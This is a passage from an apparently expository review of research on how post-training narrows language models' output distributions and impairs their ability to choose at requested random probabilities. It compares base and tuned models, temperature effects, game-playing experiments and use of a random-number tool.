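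In the same simulation, self-distillation collapsed at every penalty strength. In this method, a copy of the model receives a correct reply as an example and then acts as a teacher, favouring replies that resemble the example. Common replies are more likely both to be the example and to resemble it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues prove that even the ideal result of this method can widen the gap in probability between two equally correct replies, which the ideal result of ordinary reinforcement learning never does.

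### Rewards that are only right or wrong

Dymetman offers a different explanation, based on rewards of 1 for a valid reply and 0 for an invalid one. Without a penalty, a model that always writes the same valid proof scores 1, and so does a model that varies among a hundred valid proofs, so training on reward alone favors neither.

Even a tiny penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with the invalid replies removed and the rest rescaled. In one example, the base model gives five replies probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three are valid. The filtered model gives those three 20%, 44% and 36%. Their relative probabilities haven't changed, so filtering doesn't sharpen the distribution among valid replies.

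A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, because it would have to adjust the next-token probabilities at every branch so that invalid replies never occur and valid ones keep their relative probabilities. Memorizing one valid reply is much easier. When β is small, a slight gain in validity also outweighs a large loss of variety.

Dymetman compares two imperfect distributions over the same five replies. The first gives a valid reply 93% of the time, and its total variation distance from the filtered model is only 0.07. The second gives a valid reply 98% of the time, but it puts 88% of its probability on a single reply, and its distance is 0.54. Each distribution's score is its probability of a valid reply minus β times its KL divergence from the base model, so the second scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064. If a network could reach only these two distributions,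 weakening the KL penalty would push it towards the second, which has lost most of its variety.

A small experiment shows the same thing happening in training. Dymetman used sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and counted a sequence as valid if its first and last tokens matched. The model chose each token based only on the one before it, so it had no access to the first token when choosing the third. Nine of the 27 possible sequences were valid. The easiest way to produce a valid one was to repeat a single token.

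| β | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 at 37%, with the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 at 97% |

The filtered model assigns about 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences that aren't simple repetitions, while the trained model assigned them almost none. At small β, the trained model's distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although a model with the same limited memory could have come within about 0.37.

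This argument fits long replies better than coin tosses. A network can easily represent 50% heads when the answer is a single token, because there are no later branches to coordinate. This is harder for a model that reasons before it answers, since its overall frequency of heads depends on many possible passages of reasoning. Dymetman also found that a model with enough memory to represent the filtered model still collapsed at small β when training began from the base model. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. That result could apply to a one-token choice, but it comes from an experiment with 27 possible sequences, and Dymetman presents the wider argument as a qualitative prediction.

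Some developers leave out the penalty when they train on checkable answers. The formula then no longer singles out the filtered model, and which valid replies the model still gives depends on the path of training.

### Supervised fine-tuning copies its examples

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes log loss instead of maximizing a reward, so it should calibrate the model to the example replies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning has no built-in bias towards collapse. Some models started out less varied than the target data and others more varied, and fine-tuning could bring either kind closer to it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, the replies to between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions all had the same meaning.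 This is weak evidence of a fault, because a question with one right answer should get the same answer each time.

A model calibrated to its training examples may still be poor at choosing at random. Suppose 20 prompts in an instruction dataset ask for a random number from 1 to 10, and the example reply to 12 of them is 7. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly will output 7 for 60% of such requests. If the replies were written by another language model that nearly always outputs 7, the new model will learn to do the same.

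These effects may not show up in an exam, because twenty prompts in 100,000 have almost no influence on how a model answers questions about history or chemistry. This could explain why supervised fine-tuning did little harm to the calibration of answers in the Mistral lineage but made random choices worse in another lineage. The fine-tuning data may have contained enough varied questions to keep answers calibrated, but few varied random picks. This explanation is an inference from how log loss works, and the two results come from different models. A proper test would vary the number of random picks in the fine-tuning data and measure both answer calibration and random choice in the same model.

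### When temperature can undo the change

Temperature raises every next-token probability to the same power and rescales, so it can exactly reverse training that did the same. If training squared every next-token probability and rescaled, sampling at a temperature of 2 would restore the original probabilities.

Training on right and wrong answers can come close to this. Take two-option questions on which the base model is calibrated, a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and β = 0.5, as before. The formula gives:

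| Base model's probability for its preferred answer | After training | After training, at a temperature of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 60% |
| 80% | 93% | 80% |
| 95% | 99% | 92% |

The match isn't exact, but it may help explain why one temperature repaired most of the damage on several exams in 2022.

The same temperature of 1.9 could distort a random choice. If training rewarded both answers equally and so didn't change the model's probabilities on that prompt, the model may still give A the requested 70%, which a temperature of 1.9 would lower to 61%. A single temperature therefore can't correct a prompt that training sharpened without distorting one that it didn't.

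Temperature also can't change which option is more likely. Suppose the base model gives A 70% and B 30%, but B's reward is 0.1 higher and β = 0.05. Training lowers A to 24%. Raising the temperature then moves A towards 50% but never past it.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) provides evidence that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen, or concentrate, a model's existing probabilities. The paper compares training on correct answers with several sharpening methods. On hard competition mathematics, two sampling methods that sharpened Qwen3-4B's probabilities without further training did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on correct answers consistently improved accuracy. If the improvement had come only from sharpening, the sampling methods should have produced a similar one. When training has changed which answers a model favours, adjusting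 the temperature cannot restore the original probabilities.

Because temperature acts on one token at a time, it may be unable to reverse a change that raises the probability of every whole reply to the same power. In the earlier example with ten wordings of B, squaring the probabilities of whole replies turned an even choice into 91% for A. Taking the square root of every whole-reply probability would make the choice even again. But if the first token decides between A and B, a temperature of 2 only lowers A to 76%.

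Tomihari and Sato show that, in general, the difference between the two operations depends on how widely the possible continuations spread after each token. The next-token distribution doesn't contain that information. Some sampling methods estimate this spread, but they need much more computation than ordinary generation.

Changing the prompt can sometimes recover a spread of answers that changing the temperature can't. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list American states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to the states' relative frequencies in a large collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked directly for a state, the model kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. It had still kept a good deal of information about the spread of possible answers after post-training.

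## Base and instruction-tuned models asked to choose at random

Random choice is a good test of how post-training changes a model's probabilities, because the right probabilities are known in advance. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four instruction-tuned versions, each at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, the second also had DPO, and the third had both, followed by reinforcement learning.

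### Favourite numbers

West and Potts first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from equal, was about ten times as high or higher for the tuned models as for the base models. The tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was the closest to uniform of the four tuned models.

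But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, though by a much smaller margin. This fits the idea that models learn people's preference for 7 in pretraining and that post-training exaggerates it. The 70B model's answers were further from uniform than the 8B model's in every version, including the base.

A higher temperature didn't fix the problem either. For each tuned 8B model, West and Potts raised the temperature until the next-token distribution was at least as spread out as the base model's. The distribution over valid answers was still less uniform than the base model's, and much of the extra spread was over tokens that weren't valid answers.

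Tuning can also make a model favour a different number. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave eight open models, in base and tuned versions, sentences that break off just before a randomly chosen number, such as one describing uniform sampling from 2 up to but not including 5. Averaged over these sentences, the most likely number should have had a probability of 23%, but it had 28% in the base models and 66% in the tuned ones. The base and tuned versions favoured the same number in 48% of cases, so tuning strengthened an existing preference about half the time and otherwise replaced it.

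GPT-4o strongly favors certain answers when asked to choose at random, though it has no public base version to compare it with. When Jang and colleagues asked it 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. It answered heads for 85% of coin flips and G for 47% of random letters. When they told it not to pick 42, it never did, but it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

Some newer models are just as predictable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of its calls. GPT-5.4 varied far more, giving 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers. Uniform random choice would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 calls, so GPT-5.4's choices were still not uniform.

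### Several choices in one reply

When West and Potts asked for ten random integers in one reply, the overall counts became much more even. At 70B, all three Tülu models were slightly closer to uniform than the base model.

However, the tuned models did this by avoiding repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, and only about one in 650 such sequences has none. The base models' sequences also most often had three repeats, while those of every tuned model most often had none.

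A sequence without repeats contains ten of the eleven numbers once each, so the counts look fairly even, but the individual numbers are still predictable. Once a model that avoids repeats has given nine numbers, only two are left, and an observer can guess the tenth correctly half the time. With fair draws, the observer would be right one time in eleven.

*Failure to Mix* describes similar compensation in choices between "1" and "0". In responses to a prompt for two independent choices, each with a 49% chance of "1", the first was almost always "0" and the second was usually "1". The average was close to the target, but both choices were easy to predict.

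When asked to make ten choices in one reply, with a 15% chance of "1" each time, most of the five models tested usually gave exactly one "1". Independent draws would produce exactly one "1" only 35% of the time and none 20% of the time. Longer replies therefore bring the average closer to the target without making the choices independent. They don't help when a model has to make a single decision, because the first choice in a reply was still just as lopsided.

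### Playing against an opponent who knows the probabilities

Predictability has a direct cost in games. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's next-token probabilities and played whatever beat its likeliest move. They also tested hide-and-seek, in which the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the likeliest one. The net score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

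| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning only | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tülu, with DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Tülu, full sequence | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

The base model did best in both games at both sizes, but still played far from uniformly. Because the program always countered the model's most likely move, the share of rounds a model lost is roughly the average probability of that move. The 70B base model lost 49% of its rounds of rock-paper-scissors and Llama-Instruct lost 67%, compared with 33% for a uniform player.

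Supervised fine-tuning alone reduced performance only a little in rock-paper-scissors but much more in hide-and-seek. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern.

Some of the gap may come from the prompts. Base models often don't respond well to direct commands, so West and Potts worded some of their instructions differently for them. Wording alone seems unlikely to explain the 89-point gap between the 70B base model and Llama-Instruct in hide-and-seek.

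People are also predictable when they try to choose at random. Lovering and colleagues had ten volunteers and three OpenAI models play matching pennies, 100 rounds at a time, against a simple program that guessed each choice from the four before it. A truly random player would win half the rounds. When told to be random, the volunteers won 33%, GPT-4 Turbo 33%, GPT-4o 36% and GPT-3.5 40%. Without that instruction, the models won almost no rounds.

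### Asking for particular odds

Many situations call for uneven odds, unlike matching pennies, where the best mix is even. In its main experiment, *Failure to Mix* asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, with 100 separate calls for each probability. When asked for "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 2% of calls. All eight models tested switched abruptly from almost never giving "1" to almost always giving it as the requested probability passed 50%. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the highest setting available, had essentially no effect.

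The models do respond to the probabilities in the instruction. With even odds, Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, but when the requested probability of "sun" fell to 49%, it chose "moon" every time. This one-point change overrode a strong preference, but the model treated the likelier option as the correct answer instead of choosing it 51% of the time.

In the absent-minded driver problem, a model that behaved this way would always continue when told to continue with probability two-thirds, so it would do no better than the best fixed plan.

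Calculating the probabilities themselves didn't help the models choose according to them. One prompt in *Failure to Mix* describes a fragment of genetic sequence that matches two genes equally well. Researchers have already assigned 1,000 fragments to gene A and 1,500 to gene B, so assigning this one to A with 40% probability would preserve the proportions. All five models tested reached that conclusion in their reasoning but almost never chose A.

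The results were less regular in other settings. In a version of matching pennies with unequal stakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again switched abruptly at 50%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed more complicated curves that were also wrong. With three options instead of two, the errors differed from model to model. Models therefore commonly fail by always choosing the most likely option, but they also fail in other ways.

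Jang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's probabilities when it chose between A and B. Without any instruction about odds, the logit for A was 6.5 higher than the logit for B. Asking for 70% A and 30% B widened the gap to 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to one in favor of A. Getting a 70/30 split from those logits would take a temperature of about 17. At the maximum temperature of 2, B would still come up less than once in a thousand calls.

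Models have the same trouble when the text only implies the odds. In an example from Lovering and colleagues, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The probability of red is just above 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. The order of the options can matter more than the numbers. With 51 purple marbles and 98 white ones, GPT-4o-mini gave 99.8% to purple, which the text mentioned first. GPT-4o did much better on the same example, giving white 75.5% when the correct probability was 66%.

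Lovering and colleagues compared the models with a fixed rule that always gives 70% probability to the more numerous option. Across their marble-style examples and a set of short word problems, every model, including the base models, did worse on average than this rule. The comparison is unfair to the base models, and the same problem affects the comparison between base and tuned versions.

### How much better are the base models?

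Jang and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five target distributions. They drew 200 answers for each target and measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target. From the base to the tuned version, the average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B.

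The detailed results for Llama and Mistral appear below, followed by the calculated errors of two simple strategies. One always gives the most likely option, and the other chooses each option with equal probability, regardless of the requested odds.

| Target (%) | Llama, base | Llama, tuned | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned | Always the likeliest | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/20/20/20/20 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
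| 50/50 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

The tuned Qwen model had errors of 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50, exactly what a model would get by always giving a single most likely answer.

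Overall, the base models did no better than an even choice that ignored the instructions, which would have an average error of 0.18, or about 0.20 with the chance variation in 200 draws. All three base models had errors above 0.20 on both of the uneven five-way targets, which Jang and colleagues count as failure. Much of their advantage over the tuned models may come from weaker preferences rather than an ability to follow the requested odds.

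The three base models followed the odds to some extent on the 70/30 target. Their errors were 0.15, 0.03 and 0.08, while an even choice would have an error of 0.20. This was also the target on which tuned Llama beat its base, with an error of 0.02, so tuning doesn't make every random choice worse.

Small errors of this kind would reduce the absent-minded driver's expected payoff very little. If the probability of continuing is off by e, the expected payoff falls by 3e². An error of 0.15, like the Llama base model's, would lower it by about 0.07, while always continuing lowers it by 0.33. The same error could matter more in a game against a well-informed opponent.

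The comparison by Lovering and colleagues is also mixed. Seven of the eight tuned models scored better than their base versions on the marble-style examples, but the base models gave only 30% to 54% of their probability to the two colours in the text. The rest went to other ways of continuing the sentence, which the score counted as error. The tuned models scored better partly because they were more likely to name one of the two colours, even when they divided the probability between the colours badly.

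Sentences about picking a number from an interval allow a fairer comparison, because the base models gave 82% to 96% of their probability to valid numbers. All eight tuned models did worse than their base models on these sentences. Lovering and colleagues calculated the error as the Wasserstein distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.21 in the base models and from 0.22 to 0.71 in the tuned ones.

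These sentences always call for a uniform choice, as do several of the other tests on which base models outperform instruction-tuned models. The evidence that base models spread their choices more evenly is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can produce any given set of odds.

### Tracing the damage through training

Jang and colleagues' main comparison used different prompts for base and tuned models. The prompts for base models began with three worked examples, while tuned models received a direct request in their chat format. Several further experiments help separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

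One followed OLMo-2, an earlier release from the team behind Olmo 3, through its post-training. The average error on the same five targets rose at every stage:

| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each added about 0.09, and reinforcement learning added 0.03. Each stage started from the model produced by the one before, so these figures don't show what any stage would do on its own. Reinforcement learning might have added more to a model that was less far off to begin with.

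Mistral 7B is further evidence that the problem can appear without human feedback. Its developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, yet its error more than doubled. This would be expected if supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the patterns in its example replies, although Jang and colleagues didn't examine those replies.

Additional training alone doesn't explain why instruction-tuned models are worse at choosing at random, at least in the Qwen2.5 family. Jang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of additional tokens without instruction tuning. Its average error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version of the same base model had an error of 0.540.

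In the most direct experiment, Jang and colleagues varied the strength of the tuning. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's weights and added different fractions of the difference to the base model. Every version received the same prompt, with the same three examples, so the chat format could not affect the result.

| Share of the tuning change applied | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
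|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full instruction tuning | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The error rose fairly steadily as Jang and colleagues applied more of the change, and it kept rising when they went beyond the released model. The last column is weaker evidence than the others, because exaggerating almost any change to a network's weights might damage the network. With the full change applied, Qwen's error was 0.459 with the plain prompt and 0.540 with the chat format. This rough comparison suggests that most of the increase came from the weights rather than the format.

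The two families seem to have gone wrong in different ways. A perfect sampler would give the most likely option an average probability of 0.46 across the five targets. In Qwen2.5, the average probability of the model's top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.85 with tuning, so the tuned model was clearly too concentrated. In OLMo-2 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.48, close to the right level, but the error still increased. The tuned OLMo-2 model must therefore have given the highest probability to the wrong options, or been too concentrated on some targets and too spread out on others.

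The experiments cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A second run with different random draws reproduced all the orderings, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Jang and colleagues had no matched base versions of the larger models they tested, so it is unclear whether tuning has the same effect on those models.

### Describing the odds and drawing from them

A model whose sampling is damaged can still describe the distribution. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts with GPT-4o on the five targets. Eight asked for one random draw per call, and two asked for a description of the whole distribution.

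| Prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Statement of the model's past frequencies | 0.47 |
| Twenty example draws in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Step-by-step instructions for imagining a draw | 0.43 |
| Instructions for converting a random number into a choice | 0.48 |
| List of 20 draws in one reply | 0.03 |
| Written probabilities | 0.03 |

The other three prompts for single draws were no better than these. Telling the model exactly how it had gone wrong made little difference.

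With two options, the instructions for converting a random number into a choice failed because GPT-4o's numbers covered too narrow a range. It had to write down a number between 0 and 1, then choose A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. In 200 attempts, its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it applied the rule correctly and chose A every time. With five options, it often failed to apply the rule as well. When the target was an equal chance for each of the five, its answer matched its own number in only 37.5% of attempts.

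GPT-4o's lists of 20 have the right proportions because the model arranges them that way. It wrote the items in almost the same order in every reply, whereas the order of independent draws would vary. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list with only one item, the errors were about as large as for ordinary single draws. A user who always took the first item from a longer list would get the same answer almost every time.

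When a model writes out probabilities, another program still has to make the choice. To score GPT-4o's written probabilities, Jang and colleagues used an ordinary random-number generator to draw 200 answers from them. The low error shows that the model can specify the right odds for another program to use. *Failure to Mix* similarly reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the requested odds when explicitly asked to write code for the choice.

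Post-training may even improve the descriptions. When Jang and colleagues asked both versions of Llama 3.1 8B for lists of 20, the base model's error averaged 0.08 and the tuned model's 0.06. The difference is small, but it is in the opposite direction to the change in single draws.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other tuned models were also more accurate in lists than in single draws. Their lists were never more than 0.05 from the target, but their single draws had errors above 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average error on single draws, at 0.29.

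Small models can't always describe a distribution either. Arabi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on standard families of probability distributions, such as the one for the number of heads in a series of coin flips. For five of six families, the model identified the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time. But when it had to write out probabilities for the outcomes, the typical error was 0.71, no better than the error of its draws.

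Excessive concentration didn't cause all of this small model's mistakes. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads 67.8%, when it should have concentrated almost entirely on tails. Always choosing tails would have produced an error of only 0.005. Arabi and colleagues didn't test the model's base version, so the result doesn't show whether instruction tuning caused the mistake.

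### Training a model to match the target

Arabi and colleagues then compared ways of correcting Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, testing each on 100 targets from five families that the model had not seen in training. They subtracted the error a perfect sampler would show by chance from the measured error, so zero would mean perfect sampling. They also measured the model's general abilities with MMLU and its ability to follow instructions with IFEval.

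| Method | Median error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.589 | 58% | 51% |
| Asking the model to write out probabilities | 0.518 | 58% | 51% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58% | 51% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48% | 28% |
| Reinforcement learning on frequencies | 0.376 | 58% | 53% |

Temperature can't change which outcome is most likely, so even the best setting for each target, which the researchers chose using the right answer, removed only 19% of the error.

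Reinforcement learning removed 36%. For each prompt, the model generated 64 replies, and the reward for each reply depended on how often its outcome appeared among the other 63. The reward was higher for outcomes that came up less often than the target and lower for those that came up too often. It can favour a mix of outcomes because it depends on the whole group. A main training run took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

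Supervised training did almost as well as reinforcement learning on new families and better on the families used in training, but it badly damaged the model's general abilities. Reinforcement learning left those abilities nearly unchanged in this experiment, but when Arabi and colleagues applied it to opinion surveys and draws from an urn, the MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

The survey and urn experiments also tested whether the model could infer the odds. Training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts that stated the probabilities, and 56% to 69% on prompts where the model had to infer them from information such as the balls in the urn. Inferring the right probability is harder in the absent-minded driver problem, because it depends on the payoffs and not on a proportion that the model can count.

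Training reduced the small model's probability of heads for the biased coin to 4.1%, but the model was still an imprecise sampler, since this is about eight times the requested probability.

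## Whether a model can use its own sampling as an unbiased randomizer

Arabi and colleagues used special training to bring a small model's choices closer to the requested odds. A tempting argument suggests that ordinary pretraining should already have done this. Suppose a prompt ends with an instruction to choose A with probability two-thirds. The argument has four premises:

1. A model's next-token probabilities match the frequencies in text.
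2. In text, A follows such an instruction two-thirds of the time.
3. The deployed software draws from the model's probabilities without altering them.
4. Post-training leaves those probabilities unchanged.

If all four were true, the model would choose A two times in three. A base model has had no post-training, so only the first three need to be true for it.

### What people write after an instruction to randomise

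Next-token probabilities roughly match text on average, but requested random choices are so rare that a model can handle them badly with almost no effect on its loss. The assumption that choices in text follow their stated probabilities is even weaker. When somebody writes "I'll take A with probability two-thirds, so I choose", the next word is usually whatever the writer had in mind, since few writers roll a die first. A textbook author may pick the likelier option because it makes a natural example, and a novelist will pick the one that suits the plot.

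Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested whether base models follow a coin's bias when the text states it. They stated the bias in a sentence such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time", then measured the probabilities of heads and tails as the outcome of a flip. They used 50 wordings and rescaled the two probabilities to sum to 1, so that probability on other continuations didn't count against the models. The base models generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever bias the text stated. The Pythia models did about equally badly at all sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

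A model like this could look like a good randomizer by accident. Its fixed 70% rate of "heads" is very close to what the absent-minded driver needs if "heads" means "continue", but if "tails" means "continue", the model continues only 30% of the time.

The experiment shows that the argument fails for these base models, but not which premise is false. Perhaps heads follows such sentences about 70% of the time in the training text, or the models learned the text poorly. Counting the outcomes in the training data would show which.

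Lovering and colleagues also counted how often the numbers in their marble examples appear in text. They used a public collection of three trillion tokens because the models' developers hadn't published their training data. Base models made larger errors when one of the two marble counts was much more common in the collection than the other, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.71, even though how common a number is has no bearing on the odds of drawing a marble. The correlation may partly reflect something else, because the scores also penalised base models for continuing with words other than the two colours.

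### Continuing a record of real flips

The premise is more plausible when the text is a record of coin flips, since the next word then depends on the coin and not on a writer. The best prediction comes from the flips so far. With no other information about the coin, and every bias equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability of heads after h heads in n flips as

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

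This is 60% after two heads in three flips, and 66.7% after 67 heads in 100.

When Gupta and colleagues put such records in the prompt, the models moved towards the coin's true rate. Just three example flips made a large difference to both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some error remained even after 100 flips, when a perfect Bayesian would be very close to the true rate.

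The team also switched coins halfway through a sequence of flips, from one that landed heads 75% of the time to one that landed heads 25% of the time. The models' probabilities adjusted faster than the formula above would. A version of the formula that gives less weight to older flips fitted much better.

A model that gives recent flips more weight is an unreliable randomizer if it extends the record with its own draws. If each new flip reduced the weight of all the earlier ones by 10%, for example, three heads in a row would raise the estimated probability of heads from 67% to 76%. Every chance run of heads would make more heads likely, and the sequence would eventually settle into nearly all heads or nearly all tails. It would be safer to draw each outcome separately after the same fixed record, written with the right proportions.

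Jang and colleagues tried a similar method with GPT-4o, but including twenty example draws in the right proportions barely changed its average error. GPT-4o received the examples as part of a request, whereas the models in the coin experiment continued a sentence about flips. The experiments also used different models and options, so they don't show whether the format or GPT-4o's training made the difference.

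### The sampler and post-training

Researchers who run a model on their own computers can sample from its unaltered distribution. Foster did this with three open models, using a temperature of 1 and no truncation. All three still missed the requested odds, so an altered distribution can't fully explain why models miss them.

Instruction-tuned models' choices are usually further from the requested odds than those of their base versions. In a comparison by Lovering and colleagues, tuning reduced the entropy of the models' choices, a measure of how widely they are spread, to about half of what the correct odds would give.

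However, post-training can also improve a model's response to the instruction. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, tuned models responded somewhat more to the stated bias than base models did, especially when it was 0% or 100%. This fits the step-like behaviour in the previous section. A tuned model is better at identifying which option the instruction favours, but then chooses the other one too rarely.

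### Six models and nine probabilities

The most thorough test of current models is Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?*, from November 2026. It covers three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open ones (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). Each prompt named two letters and told the model to choose one with a stated probability and the other with the remaining probability. The stated probabilities were 1%, 10%, 25%, one-third, 50%, two-thirds, 75%, 90% and 99%.

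Foster wrote twelve versions of every prompt, with different letters and both listing orders, and began a new conversation for each decision. The commercial models made 120 decisions at each probability and the open models 480. In the main comparison, all six models reasoned before answering. Some of the prompts also offered a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1.

| Model | Average error, no tool | Average error, tool | Choices of A at a target of 67%, no tool | Choices of A at a target of 67%, tool |
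|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points | 100% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 100% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 100% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 100% | 66% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 99% | 67% |

Without the tool, the commercial models chose the less likely letter in only 6 of 2,880 decisions with uneven odds, and all six were Luna's. The average errors understate the problem. A rule that always picked the likelier letter, and split evenly at 50%, would be off by 33 points at a target of two-thirds but by only one point at targets of 1% and 99%. Its average error across the nine targets would be 15.4 points.

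Hidden sampler settings are unlikely to explain the commercial results. If a model gave A a probability of two-thirds and its provider secretly used a temperature of 0.5, A would come up 80% of the time, not in all 120 decisions.

Reasoning made choices more deterministic. When Qwen3.8 answered immediately, it partly followed the odds, choosing A 31% of the time at a target of one-third and 89% at a target of two-thirds. With reasoning, its average error doubled from 9.1 to 18.4 points, and it chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 decisions with uneven odds. Nemotron chose the less likely letter 1,450 times when it answered immediately and 46 times when it reasoned. Gemma 4 always chose the more likely letter even without reasoning at every temperature from 0.25 to 1.5, so reasoning could not make its choices more deterministic. At a temperature of 2, only 80% of its replies were valid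 answers.

Reasoning could in principle help a model choose at random, because the model could simulate a die roll and act on the result. Foster searched the reasoning for phrases that state an imagined outcome and found them in 82% of Nemotron's replies and 65% of Gemma 4's. But these rolls come from the same next-token probabilities as the rest of the model's text. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter, as it sometimes would have if it had simulated fair rolls and followed them.

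When the models were shown their earlier choices, most made a different error by alternating too often. In sequences of ten decisions at even odds, five of the six models switched letters 80% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for independent choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained each letter exactly five times, compared with about 12 expected from independent choices. At a target of one-third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, again compared with about 12. The three commercial models still nearly always chose the likelier letter when the odds were uneven.

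With the random-number tool, the errors of all six models fell to about the level expected from chance alone. Four models used the tool for every decision, and the other two nearly always did. They usually chose the named letter if the number was below that letter's stated probability.

Foster tested no base models, so the experiment doesn't directly show what pretraining alone produces. The models tested were also mostly the smaller or faster members of their families, and larger ones might do better.

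### Matching pennies with and without a tool

In the second half of the experiment, the models were not told what probabilities to use. They played Foster's version of matching pennies, in which a factor k multiplies Row's prize when Row plays Top and Column plays Left. Raising k lowers Column's equilibrium probability of Left, but Row should still play Top half the time, because Row's equilibrium probability depends on Column's prizes, which don't change.

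Without the tool, every model favored Top, the move with Row's larger possible prize. At k = 8, the models played Top in 95% to 99.7% of rounds. In a 2001 experiment with the same ratio of prizes, 96% of human subjects also played Top.

At k = 2, where each player chooses both actions with equal probability in equilibrium, Row chose Top almost exactly half the time overall. This happened because Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its Row decisions, and Foster had listed each action first equally often. Anyone who knew the order could have predicted every choice.

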